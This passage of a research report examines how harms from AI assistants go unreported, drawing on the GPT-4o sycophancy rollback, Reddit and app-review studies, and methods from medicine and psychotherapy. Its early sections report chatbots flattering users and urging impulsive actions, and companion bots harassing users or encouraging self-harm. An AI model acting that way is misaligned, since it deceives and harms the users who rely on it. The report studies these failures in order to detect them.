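In April 2025, the GPT-4o update mentioned earlier received good ratings but drew public complaints. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the effect went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". An assistant that behaved this way would have told the woman to send her message.

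User ratings helped cause the fault that they later failed to detect. OpenAI trains its models with reward signals, scores that make some kinds of answer more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, gave the simpler explanation that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

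OpenAI then tried the new model on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different people. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage all suggested that users liked it. The company's automated tests also looked good, although none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B and automated test results.

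The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

Dai and colleagues, in their paper on individual reporting, say that OpenAI noticed because enough people had posted about the same problem. OpenAI is vaguer, saying that staff spent the weekend monitoring early use and "internal signals, including user feedback", and thanking everyone who spoke up. Thumbs-down ratings may therefore have helped once the model had reached all users. But the ratings from the test were clearly misleading, and the company reversed its decision within days of a public outcry.

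The flattery was easy to share, and users could see it on the screen without first being harmed by it. A person who sees thousands of others suddenly getting the same absurd praise has no reason to blame a badly written prompt.

Training on human preferences does not always produce this fault. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, had Claude answer each one up to 32 times, and used a standard preference model, a program trained to predict which answer people would prefer, to pick the best. Giving the model more answers to choose from made its picks neither much more nor much less disempowering, so it did not protect against the harm.

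After the episode, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases and would be willing to block a launch because of testers' impressions, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That is a sensible correction for harms that users eventually notice, but someone who is still happy with a false belief a year later will report high satisfaction.

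### What people post in public

Counting forum posts can reveal slower changes. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analysed 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between December 2022 and November 2025. A program sorted the posts into recurring topics that were not specified in advance, and the researchers tracked how common each topic was over time. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Their monitoring method, run on the posts available at the time, would have detected the rise by October 2024, about six months before the sycophantic update.

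That is an impressive result for a free source of data, although the researchers designed the method knowing what had happened. The method detects changes in what people talk about. A post about an emotional attachment to ChatGPT may come from someone who is delighted with it, so a developer can use the trend to decide where to look, but not to determine whether anyone has been harmed.

What people think is worth posting about changes over time. Posts about programming with ChatGPT became less common over the three years, and the researchers suggest that people had got used to it or moved to more specialised forums. Posts about a harm could also become less common, even if the harm continued. If everyone comes to expect that an assistant makes people worse at writing letters, people may not post about it.

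The people who post are also few and unrepresentative. The posts came from 89,346 accounts. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users by late 2025, which is roughly 9,000 users for every account. Reddit's users tend to be young, male, white and educated. The researchers dropped posts with fewer than two comments to remove spam, and gave popular posts more weight when finding topics. If the woman wrote about her sister and nobody replied, her post would not be in the data.

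Some forums do attract people who blame themselves. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and one about chatbot addiction. The largest group of themes was difficulty controlling one's own use, at about 39% of the posts in their breakdown. One person, posting publicly under a pseudonym among people with the same problem, described a year of dependence on a chatbot during a lonely period. The dependence ended when the bot wrote something disgusting and the person felt "so much guilt and shame".

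A developer could easily overlook such a post, because the writer is asking for support and doesn't complain about a product. The word "addiction" also draws attention to the user's self-control. To find these accounts, an analyst would have to search for mentions of shame, relapse and attempts to quit as well as criticism of the company. That search would still miss anyone who doesn't think of their use as an addiction. The posts also can't show how common these experiences are among users in general, because the communities exist to discuss harm from AI.

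Screenshots give stronger evidence of what a chatbot did. *My Replika Cheated on Me and She Liked It* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined 35,390 excerpts from conversations with Replika, a companion app, posted by 10,149 people. It identified six kinds of harmful chatbot behaviour, including verbal abuse, privacy violations and encouragement of self-harm. Harassment and violence were the most frequent. An analyst can recognise such behaviour in the excerpts without knowing whom the user blames. But users chose which lines to show, and they naturally chose lines that look shocking on their own.

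### App reviews, and reports by relatives

Reviews in app stores come from a wider public than Reddit, but most reviewers want something fixed. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) analysed 210,840 Google Play reviews of Character.AI from May 2023 to September 2025. About a quarter, 53,927, gave one or two stars. These mainly complained about content filters, failed logins, advertisements, crashes and the chatbot's replies getting worse. Common phrases included "please fix app" and "bring back old".

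*Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), a study of several companion apps, likewise found that reviewers mentioned technical faults more than any other problem. It attributes this to people using bad reviews to ask for technical support. A crash also stops users from doing anything else, and they are unlikely to think they caused it by wording a request badly.

A small subset of the Character.AI reviews did mention mental health or addiction, with phrases such as "high chance becoming addicted" and "please take advice stop using". Several of these phrases read as warnings to other people, especially teenagers. People may find it easier to warn others than to admit being harmed themselves, so it could be worth treating a warning as a possible sign that the reviewer was harmed.

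Munira and Manikonda looked for themes only in the negative reviews, which suited their interest in dissatisfaction. But this approach can miss harm, as can reading only the thumbs-down ratings. A user may give a chatbot five stars and write that they can't get through a day without it. An analyst looking for dependence should therefore read the positive reviews too.

Reviews can detect some serious harms. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) draws on reviews of Replika in which users described unwanted sexual behaviour by the chatbot. Some said it had claimed to be watching them through their camera. One had expected "a sweet, innocent app", and another wrote that the app had traumatised them. These users noticed the harm at once and blamed the app, because they had done nothing to invite it. The reviews are good evidence that this harm existed, and a developer could have acted on them.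 But they don't show that reviews would also detect harm from advice that users asked for and then followed.

Other people can sometimes report harms that the user doesn't. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports, some from parents, siblings and partners. Its form for relatives asks how the person's behaviour or emotions changed after they began using the AI. A partner can answer that even if the user still believes everything the chatbot told them, or is too ashamed to talk about it. The harms in the study also include death by suicide, which only someone else can report.

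However, the form reaches only relatives who have noticed the change and connected it with a chatbot. Many relatives don't know the person uses one. In the invented case, the sister was also hurt and has the message on her phone, but she thinks the woman wrote it.

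## Estimating how much voluntary reporting misses: methods from medicine

A developer who checks ratings against conversations can learn how users rated the harmful exchanges that reviewers could find, but not how much harm happened after the conversation ended and was never reported. Regulators and hospitals have the same problem because they also depend on voluntary reports, and medical researchers have spent decades measuring what those reports miss.

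In the basic method, researchers take a defined group of patients and count the harms without using any reports, for instance by having doctors read the patients' medical records. This count is the reference standard. The researchers then look for each of these harms in the reporting system, and the share they find is the system's detection rate.

No reference standard is complete, since a doctor reading a record can't count a harm that nobody wrote down. Such harms probably didn't reach the reporting system either, so the method tends to overestimate the share of harms that get reported.

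### Drug reactions

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared voluntary reports of drug reactions with a more intensive search for them. The median underreporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the results ran from 82% to 98%.

A regulator can't convert the number of reports for a new drug into a number of reactions without doing a new search, because the multiplier depends on what share of reactions go unreported. If 94% do, 100 reports represent about 1,700 reactions. At 82%, they represent about 560, and at 98%, 5,000. A developer has even less reason to apply any of these figures to an assistant.

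Serious reactions are not reliably reported more often. In general practice, the median share that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in hospitals it was still 95% for the serious ones. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which large areas of skin die and peel away. Only 4% of 674 cases reached the national reporting programme. Nobody could overlook such a reaction, so most of the missing reports must have been lost after it was noticed. But at one Australian centre, staff had submitted reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions, which suggests that local habits strongly affect reporting.

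### Harm in hospitals

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has applied the method to hospitals twice. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) used a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Reviewers screened the patients' diagnoses, records and readmissions, and doctors then read the 420 cases flagged as possible harm. They counted 302 harm events. HHS OIG described each event to the hospital where it happened and asked whether an incident reporting system had captured it. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) traced events from a later sample in a similar way.

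| | 2012 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Month of discharge | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Patients sampled | 780 | 770 |
| Harm events that hospitals answered about | 293 | 266 |
| Captured | 14% | 35% |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | – | 16% |
| What counted as capture | Incident reporting | Incident reporting or other surveillance |

A companion memo, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), takes the drop from 86% to 49% as a sign of improvement. Part of the drop may come from a change in what was counted, shown in the last row of the table. The 2012 figure covers only incident reports, which depend on staff deciding to write one, while the 2025 figure also counts harm that hospitals found by looking for it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*,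 hospitals most often flagged the captured events through a review of medical records (54%) or real-time patient monitoring (40%). Active surveillance therefore found many of the captured events, and we can't tell whether staff became more willing to report. The hospitals' reviewers also read the same kind of record as the inspector general's doctors, which made both more likely to find the same events.

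In both studies, the most common reason for missing an event was that staff hadn't considered it harm. In the 2012 study, administrators gave this kind of explanation for 62% of all events. Often staff had seen no error or had regarded the event as an expected side effect. In the 2025 study, staff hadn't considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* adds that for another 20%, staff said they couldn't distinguish the event from the patient's underlying disease.

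Trained people with the patient in front of them failed to notice these harms or to attribute them correctly. A user of an assistant can just as easily blame a problem that already existed, as a clinician might blame an underlying disease. The woman who quarrelled with her sister was already in the quarrel when she opened the assistant, so she could naturally see the silence as its next stage.

Reminding staff to report would have solved only part of the problem. HHS OIG calculated that if staff had reported every event of a kind they commonly report, the share captured in the 2012 study would have risen from 14% to 38%. It also found that hospitals had reported only 1% of the same events to state reporting systems, and explained that hospitals had mostly failed to identify the events, rather than neglecting to pass on events they knew about.

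### Why patients stay silent

A hospital nurse has a professional duty to report. The user of an assistant is more like a patient, who has no such duty and may not know that anyone wants to hear from them. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023) note in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* that patients sent only 9% of drug-reaction reports in 2014.

Few injured patients complain about their care either. *Relationship Between Complaints and Quality of Care in New Zealand* (Bismark, Brennan and Paterson, 2006) matched complaints to the national health commissioner with hospital records in which reviewers had already identified injuries. Most injuries led to no complaint. The injuries that led to complaints were severe, and elderly, poor or Pacific patients were less likely to complain. In a Norwegian survey, *Doctors are to blame for perceived medical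 adverse events*, about 40% of people who had experienced an adverse event considered complaining, but only about 10% complained in writing.

Patients are more likely to speak up when they only have to mention the matter to someone. *What Do Patients and Their Carers Do to Support the Safety*, a review of research on cancer care, describes a study in which 17% of patients had experienced an "unusual event" and 61% of those had spoken to a health professional about it. The rest thought the event was trivial, or that raising it would question the staff's competence.

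Other patients doubt that reporting is safe or useful. In interviews for *I just have to take it*, most kidney patients who learned that their hospital had a phone line for safety concerns said they probably wouldn't use it, mainly because they feared reprisals from staff. One said, "I cannot know what the doctor is doing, if it's right or not." *Patient-informed exploration of the aftermath of a diagnostic problem or mistake*, a US survey, asked 530 people why they hadn't reported a diagnostic problem. Almost 44% thought it would do no good, and about 22% had no way to report anonymously.

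Someone who thinks a complaint would be useless or invite revenge usually believes that another person made the mistake. In the diagnostic survey, only people who say that they or someone close to them experienced a mishap are asked about reporting. A patient who thinks, "I described my symptoms badly", might not count what happened as a mishap, and so would never reach that question.

Research on drug reactions comes closest to covering self-blame, because it often sorts people's reasons for not reporting using a list that includes guilt. W.H.W. Inman proposed the list in the 1970s to explain why doctors don't report. It became known as the "seven deadly sins", although later versions contain more than seven. Costa and colleagues applied it to 13 studies of patients. The table gives the main reasons and how many of the studies each appeared in.

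| Reason | What it means for a clinician | Patient studies |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Doesn't know what to report, or how | 10 |
| Complacency | Believes that only safe drugs reach the market | 6 |
| Lethargy | Has no time or interest, or puts it off | 6 |
| Diffidence | Fears looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion | None |
| Indifference | Thinks one case adds nothing to medical knowledge | None |
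| Fear | Worries about a lawsuit or an investigation | None |
| Guilt | Has given a treatment that may have harmed a patient | None |

Inman's list has a category for the doctor's guilt but none for the guilt of a patient who misread the leaflet or took the tablets with alcohol. Costa and colleagues also collected other reasons for not reporting, such as having stopped the medicine or thinking that reporting was the doctor's job, and self-blame isn't among those either. Some of the studies let patients answer in their own words, so this is weak evidence that patients seldom give self-blame as a reason. But the studies asked about reactions to a drug, and people who thought they had made themselves ill by taking it wrongly may not have thought of those episodes when they answered.

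*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies and doesn't list guilt among the reasons for underreporting. Diffidence, the fear of looking foolish, appeared in 29 of the studies. This is the closest result to the embarrassment of a user who followed bad advice, but it describes professionals who worry about being wrong in front of colleagues. These studies give good reason to expect that most harmed users will stay silent, but they didn't measure how often self-blame is the cause.

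### How incomplete reports can still reveal a problem

Regulators keep voluntary reporting, despite what it misses, because it can detect harms that are too rare for clinical trials. Lexchin (2015) points out in *Why are there deadly drugs?* that trials typically enrol at most 5,000 patients, so researchers may never see a side effect that affects fewer than about 1 in 1,700. Once a million people take the drug, a reaction that affects 1 in 10,000 will harm 100 of them. If 6% of those cases are reported, the regulator will receive six reports. That is enough to start an investigation if the reaction is a kind of liver failure that is otherwise very rare.

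Common complaints are harder to interpret, because some people will get a headache while taking any drug. Analysts therefore ask whether a reaction makes up an unusually large part of the reports about one drug. A standard measure is the reporting odds ratio, which takes four counts. In this invented example, the reaction is liver injury:

| Reports | Liver injury | All other reactions |
|---|---|---|
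| Drug X | a = 24 | b = 96 |
| All other drugs | c = 300 | d = 6,000 |

reporting odds ratio = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (24 ÷ 96) ÷ (300 ÷ 6,000) = 5

A ratio of 1 would mean that liver injury makes up the same share of reports about drug X as of reports about other drugs. A ratio of 5 is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the drug caused the injuries, since doctors may be giving drug X to people whose livers were already failing. The calculation doesn't require knowing how many people took each drug.

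It also works when most reactions go unreported. If people report 6% of all reactions, the true numbers behind the table are 400, 1,600, 5,000 and 100,000, and (400 ÷ 1,600) ÷ (5,000 ÷ 100,000) is also 5. The underreporting cancels out because 94% is missing from each of the four cells.

If the share that people report differs between cells, the result is:

reporting odds ratio = true odds ratio × (share of a × share of d) ÷ (share of b × share of c)

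Some unequal reporting cancels out too. If people report only 1% of liver injuries but 10% of other reactions, whichever drug they took, the extra factor is still 1. It differs from 1 only when people report this reaction to this drug unusually often or rarely.

This helps a developer who is comparing two versions of an assistant. Users may blame themselves for most of the messages they regret sending and hardly ever for deleted files, but the comparison will still work if those rates are the same for both versions.

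### When underreporting is unequal

Reporting varies widely between harms. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders*, divided the number of voluntary reports in the UK by the number of matching hospital admissions for 20 types of reaction. The results ranged from 0 to 130%. A figure above 100% means there were more reports than recorded admissions, so the hospital statistics must have missed some reactions or classified them differently.

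Staff are usually most likely to report sudden, visible harms. In HHS OIG's 2012 study, they reported every fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. *Epidemiology of patient safety incidents in a long-term rehabilitative hospital in KwaZulu-Natal* cites research in which falls, pressure ulcers and drug-related events made up most of the reports but only 26% of the harm that reviewers found in case notes. Some hospital administrators told HHS OIG that such gaps could draw resources towards falls and away from slower harms such as blood clots.

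People also seem less likely to report reactions they have been told to expect. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) studied eye drops for glaucoma. Callers telephoned 246 patients in Peru up to three times over 60 days and asked about reactions. Eye irritation, which the product information mentions, made up 81% of the reactions they found, but only 25% of those in voluntary reports the manufacturer had received from 13 countries. Reactions that the product information doesn't mention made up 3 of the 94 that callers found and 19 of the 75 in voluntary reports. The numbers are small, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance. However, all the researchers work for the manufacturer, and the two groups of patients lived in different places.

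A warning could therefore distort a comparison between two versions of an assistant. Suppose a new version writes harsher messages, and the developer has also added a line under each draft asking the user to check its tone. The number of people who damage a relationship doubles from 10,000 to 20,000, but the warning halves the share of those who notice the harm and trace it to the assistant, from 10% to 5%. The other shares are the same as in the earlier comparison of damaged relationships with deleted files, and deleted files are as common as before.

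| | Damaged relationships | Reports of them | Deleted files | Reports of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10,000 | 15 | 10,000 | 90 |
| New version | 20,000 | 15 | 10,000 | 90 |

The true odds ratio for the new version is 2, but the reporting odds ratio is (15 ÷ 90) ÷ (15 ÷ 90), which is 1. The developer would see the same number of complaints as before and might well conclude that the new warning had done no harm. Reports can also increase when harm has not. Ten of the 34 hospital administrators whom HHS OIG interviewed said their data were sometimes hard to interpret, for example because more reports of an event could mean either more events or better reporting.

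To estimate how many harms voluntary reporting misses, the developer needs a second source of cases. Collecting more voluntary reports won't help, because every report comes from someone who blamed the assistant.

### Estimating the cases that nobody found

Researchers can sometimes use two sources to estimate how many cases are in neither. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. A biologist catches 200 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. Later she catches 150 fish and finds marks on 30. The second catch contained 30 of the 200 marked fish, or 15%, so those 150 fish are probably about 15% of all the fish in the lake, which gives a total of about 1,000.

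The same arithmetic works for people who have come to harm. Suppose report forms identify 200 of them, public posts identify 150, and 30 people appear in both:

estimated total = 200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000

The two sources have found 320 different people, so the estimate is that another 680 exist whom neither source found.

This depends on several assumptions. The sources must cover the same kind of harm, and the analyst must be able to tell when the same person appears in both. Appearing in one source must also not make a person more or less likely to appear in the other. The last assumption fails badly when people blame themselves. Suppose that 1,000 harmed people blame the assistant and another 4,000 blame themselves, and that those 4,000 neither fill in forms nor write posts. The sources still contain 200 and 150 people, with 30 in common, so the estimate is still 1,000 even though 5,000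 people were harmed. Collecting more reports from the same sources would not reveal the other 4,000.

The estimate remains far too low even if some of them do report the harm. Suppose 2% of the 4,000 fill in a form and 1.5% write a post, a tenth of the rates for people who blame the assistant. In total, about 280 people now fill in the form, 210 write a post and 31 do both, which raises the estimate only to about 1,900. A developer who treated this as the total would miss more than three-fifths of the harm while believing that it had corrected for underreporting.

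The developer could solve this problem by replacing public posts with a follow-up of randomly chosen users. Suppose the follow-up identifies 15% of harmed people, regardless of whom they blame. It would find 750 of the 5,000, including 30 of the 200 who filled in a form. The estimate would then be 200 × 750 ÷ 30 = 5,000, which is correct. The report forms can stay biased because only one of the two sources has to be equally likely to find every harmed person. In practice, the people who agree to a follow-up will differ from those who refuse. If people who blame themselves refuse more often, the estimate will again be too low, though probably by much less than with forms and posts.

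Real data can violate the other assumptions too. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, a Dutch study, compared a review of patient records with complaints, legal claims and incident reports. The review identified 441 patients with adverse events, the reports involved 348 patients, and only 16 patients were in both groups. The formula would give a total of about 9,600 harmed patients. But many of the reports concerned situations that the reviewers hadn't counted as adverse events, so the overlap was small partly because the two sources were measuring different things. The researchers sensibly treated the reports as useful information about other problems. A developer should check that its two sources use the same definition of harm before applying the formula.

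Matching people across records is also harder for an AI developer than for a hospital. Anthropic, for example, removes users' identities from their ratings, so an analyst there couldn't tell whether someone who clicked thumbs-down had also sent a complaint. A developer would need to ask participants for permission to match their records.

### What carries over to assistants

A developer can copy the design of the hospital studies by choosing users at random, establishing what happened to them, and only then looking up whether they complained. It can also ask why each case was not reported, as HHS OIG did, since the reasons show which step in the reporting process failed. The main practical difficulty is establishing what happened, and hospitals have three advantages in doing so.

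Hospitals have staff who watch patients. In the 2012 study, nurses wrote 31 of the 40 incident reports and discovered 24 of the events by observing patients during ordinary care. A nurse can notice a fall even if the patient blames herself for it or is too confused to mention it. Users of AI assistants have no equivalent observer when, for example, they send a message to a sister.

Hospitals also record outcomes. A patient's chart shows bleeding after a drug was taken, and a doctor can read it years later. An assistant's log usually ends with the advice, so even a perfect reader of the woman's log couldn't count the harm. The closest medical precedent is to ask patients. *Patient safety in primary care* describes a survey in which 29% of 2,582 hospital patients reported "negative effects" of their care, and physicians who reviewed these cases classified 71% of them as adverse events. Patients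 reported the effects and physicians classified them, which is the division of labour suggested earlier for people who blame themselves.

Finally, people in medicine at least partly agree on what counts as harm. HHS OIG's doctors counted an event if, for example, it prolonged a hospital stay, caused permanent harm or required treatment. But TechTarget quotes the inspector general's finding that definitions "vary widely across hospitals", and narrow definitions were a common reason hospitals missed events. No comparable list exists for assistants. Reviewers might disagree about whether a month of silence between sisters is harm or an ordinary family quarrel. A developer would have to write its own definition before collecting data, have two people apply it separately, and publish how often they disagreed. Otherwise it could lower its reported rate of harm by narrowing the definition.

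A reference study with these weaknesses can still be worth doing, and it needn't be enormous. Suppose a developer follows up 10,000 users who asked for relationship advice, and reviewers conclude that 200 of them were harmed. If none of the 200 had complained, the developer could be about 95% confident that complaints detect less than 1.5% of this harm among similar users, because at a rate of 1.5% or more, the chance of finding no complaints would be at most about 5%. That would be enough to show that a lack of complaints shouldn't be treated as evidence of safety, although the study couldn't distinguish a detection rate of 1% from the 0.075% in the invented example.

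## Tracking how people fare instead of waiting for complaints: lessons from psychotherapy

A developer that followed up 10,000 users once would learn how many of them came to harm in that period, but not how users of the next version will fare. Some psychotherapy services instead ask every client at every session how things are going, and look into any case where the answers are worse than expected. The client doesn't have to complain, or even think the therapy is at fault.

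Psychotherapy is a closer comparison for AI assistants than drugs or surgery, because the help consists of talk and its success depends partly on what clients say and what they do afterwards. When therapy fails, clients can easily conclude that they held back or didn't try hard enough, much as the woman who quarrelled with her sister could tell herself that she should have mentioned the lost job. But self-blame is probably more common among therapy clients than among users of AI assistants, because many clients arrive depressed, and depressed people tend to blame themselves for many things.

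### How clients explain a therapy that failed

Radcliffe, Masterson and Martin (2018), in *Clients' Experience of Non-Response to Psychological Therapy*, interviewed eight people who had completed therapy with Britain's National Health Service and felt no better for it. Five had blamed themselves for their problems before therapy began. The researchers didn't count how many also blamed themselves for the therapy's failure. In their results, they say "some" did, including one person with an "overwhelming feeling that I'd got it wrong", but in their discussion they suggest that most did. One participant thought the therapist should have been more focused, but also described "thinking it's my fault".

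Six of the eight participants had hidden things from their therapist, and six had gone along passively with whatever happened in the sessions. One of them kept turning up and "just trying to please her", then went home frustrated at having wasted another session. Participants had known for some time that the therapy was going nowhere, but the therapist, who was best placed to act on this, often didn't hear about it.

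Eight people can't show how common any of this is, and whom people blame depends on the setting. Radcliffe and colleagues contrast their participants with young Swedish adults in psychoanalytic therapy, who attributed their lack of progress to passive, distant therapists.

*Understanding Non-Response in Psychotherapy* (Carrington, 2022), a doctoral thesis from the University of Leeds, combined 21 interview-based studies, including the one just described. The studies covered 155 clients and 32 therapists in total. Of the 18 studies that contained clients' accounts, clients described feeling broken, undeserving or hopeless about change in 13, and holding back in 14. These figures count studies, so a single client could be enough to add a study to the total. Some clients blamed themselves for the failure, while others blamed their therapist for giving too little guidance.

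The thesis also suggests why clients who are unhappy with therapy keep quiet about it. One client hadn't raised a problem because they believed the therapist "would know where to steer the course". In one of the Swedish studies, patients frankly criticised their therapy when researchers asked about it, but had never raised the criticism directly in therapy.

*How Does Therapy Harm?* (Curran, Parry and colleagues, 2019) draws on 32 research studies and 27 sources of personal testimony, such as blogs and book chapters. It lists self-blame among the effects of bad therapy, along with self-hatred, doubt, guilt and shame. It doesn't count how often self-blame occurred, and a count would mean little because the researchers deliberately chose the most detailed accounts of harm. The paper also lists "blaming" among the things therapists did to clients. One client who had complained formally found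 that "writing a complaint helped me put the blame where it belongs". People normally decide who is to blame before they complain, but complaining helped this client settle who was at fault.

Public posts are no better for counting self-blame. Steinbrenner, Lalk and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring negative experiences in psychotherapy using an NLP approach*, extracted 28,079 passages about dissatisfaction with therapy from posts by 5,362 Reddit users and used a program to sort them by topic. One of the groups is called "Blaming the therapist", but none is named after self-blame. The program left about 29% of the passages unsorted, and an analyst who read only the named groups would have missed these. One of the researchers' two examples of an unsorted passage came from someone who had changed therapists and begun to feel that they themselves were the problem.

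Some clients blame themselves when therapy fails, but we can't tell what share do. There is stronger evidence that clients hide their dissatisfaction.

### Counting negative effects

A survey of a random sample can find harms without relying on people to come forward. Strauss, Gawlytta and colleagues (2021), in *Negative effects of psychotherapy*, screened 5,562 adults in Germany and interviewed 244 who were having therapy or had had it in the previous six years. The interviewers asked whether each of 20 negative effects, such as sleep problems, unpleasant memories and not understanding the treatment, had happened, how burdensome it was, and whether the treatment or something else had caused it.

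In the sample, 83.2% of people had experienced at least one negative effect, and 56.6% attributed at least one to the treatment. So about 65 people, or 27% of the sample, had experienced negative effects but didn't attribute any of them to the treatment.

Many of the 65 may have been right to blame "something else". A depressed person can sleep badly whatever the therapist does. Others may have been harmed by therapy without realizing it, and some may have blamed themselves. The survey can't separate these groups, because "something else" could mean a divorce, an illness or the client's own failings. It also can't show that the 56.6% were right to attribute an effect to therapy, or that the effect was harmful in the long run. The most common effect, the return of unpleasant memories, affected 57.8% of the sample and can be part of a therapy that works.

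The gap is still informative. If the interviewers had asked only about bad effects of therapy, these 65 people would have had nothing to report, and nobody could have examined what had happened to them. (The next section deals with how to word such questions.)

Clients' opinions of their therapists were a weak guide to these effects. On average, 88.6% agreed with statements describing a good working relationship, although more than half of the sample attributed a negative effect to the treatment. Those who attributed more negative effects to therapy tended to rate the relationship lower, but the correlation was only −0.38, so one measure accounts for about 15% of the variation in the other. Likewise, the users who rate an AI assistant highly could include many who have had a bad experience with it.

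The results also depend heavily on the question. In a survey of 14,587 therapy patients in England and Wales, which Strauss and colleagues cite, only 5.2% reported lasting bad effects, whereas the German figures include effects that passed quickly. Faulty memory may also have distorted the German figures, since the former clients who gave an end date had finished therapy an average of 2.6 years earlier. And only 65% of those eligible agreed to an interview, so unhappy clients could be over- or underrepresented.

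### What therapists fail to see

Therapists can underestimate how many clients will get worse, so their judgment may not be enough to catch harm that clients don't complain about. *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback* (de Wilde Brand, Clarke and Arntz, 2022) summarises a 2005 study by Hannan and colleagues in which therapists predicted how 550 clients would fare. The therapists expected three to deteriorate, meaning to end therapy worse than they began it, but 40 did.

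Questionnaires did much better. In the same study, 492 patients filled one in before every session. By the third session, the scores had identified 86% of the 36 who went on to deteriorate. However, de Wilde Brand and colleagues give no figure for false alarms, and a method can find nearly every bad case by raising the alarm about nearly everybody. Suppose the questionnaire had also flagged 20% of the other 456 patients. Only 31 of about 122 alerts, or one in four, would then have been correct. That could still be useful, because talking to 122 patients about their progress takes much less time than investigating all 492.

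Therapists miss a lot despite having years of training and sitting in the same room as their clients, partly because some clients hide their feelings. Therapists may also want to believe that they are helping. One who did notice a problem told an interviewer, in a study that Carrington included, "I wasn't doing her any good and yet I carried on." An assistant has even less to go on, because it sees only the text that the user types.

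People sometimes reveal things when asked a routine question that they don't bring up themselves. At the Dutch clinic that de Wilde Brand and colleagues studied, a research assistant who took no part in the treatment interviewed patients every three months. One patient had been self-injuring but hadn't talked about it in therapy, and the therapist learned of it from the interview results.

### How routine outcome monitoring works

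Routine outcome monitoring turns such questions into a regular part of treatment. Services differ in the details, but the usual steps are these:

1. The client answers a short questionnaire at each session. Van Oenen, Schipper and colleagues (2013), in *Efficacy of immediate patient feedback in emergency psychiatry*, describe a system with four questions before the session, on how the client is doing, and four afterwards, on how the session went.
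2. Statisticians work out an expected course from the scores of earlier clients. *A routine outcome measure for youth mental health* describes the method, called growth curve modelling, which estimates an average starting score and an average rate of change.
3. They choose a threshold near the bottom of the range of scores that clients normally have at that stage.
4. If a client's score falls below the threshold, the system alerts the therapist, and in some versions the client too. They discuss what has gone wrong and may change the treatment.

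In its simplest form, the expected course is a straight line:

expected score after t sessions = starting score + average change per session × t

Suppose higher scores are better, and clients who start at 18 usually gain 2 points a session. After three sessions the expected score is 24, and the service might set the alert threshold at 19. A client who still scores 18 would then trigger an alert without having got worse, because most similar clients would have improved by then.

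Comparing patients with an expected course of recovery comes closer to this report's definition of harm than a before-and-after comparison does, because harm depends on what would otherwise have happened. But the expected course is based on other people who received the same kind of therapy. If the therapy made everyone recover more slowly, that would become the expected course and nobody would trigger an alert.

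An alert also doesn't show why a client is doing badly. *Why do patients go off track?* found that suicidality, motivation for therapy and events in patients' lives helped predict who would depart from the expected course, while the quality of the relationship with the therapist did not. A therapist who receives an alert still has to find out whether the client has lost a job or the therapy is making things worse.

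### Whether monitoring helps clients

Early trials of feedback were encouraging. Van Oenen and colleagues report that a first meta-analysis, of three studies, found an effect size of 0.39. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In a second meta-analysis, of five studies, feedback cut the share of clients who deteriorated from 20% to 12% and raised the share who clearly improved from 22% to 45%. Michael Lambert, who developed the questionnaire used in many of these studies, led both analyses.

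Knaup's meta-analysis of twelve studies found that feedback had an average effect of only 0.10, which had disappeared by follow-up. Feedback worked better when it was frequent and went to both therapist and client. De Jong then ran two studies among patients with a range of psychiatric disorders and found no overall benefit in either. In the first, patients who were not progressing as expected benefited only if their therapists reported using the feedback.

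The case for monitoring is strongest for patients who are already doing badly. *Negative effects in psychotherapy* (Rozental, Castonguay and colleagues, 2018) cites research in which monitoring cut the deterioration rate from 23.2% to 15.2%, and to 8.5% when therapists also received tools for solving the problem. The 23.2% is far above the 5% to 8.2% that Curran and colleagues give for therapy patients in general, presumably because it describes patients who were already doing badly. Rozental and colleagues, who include Lambert, conclude that alerts reduce failure but don't make therapy more effective overall.

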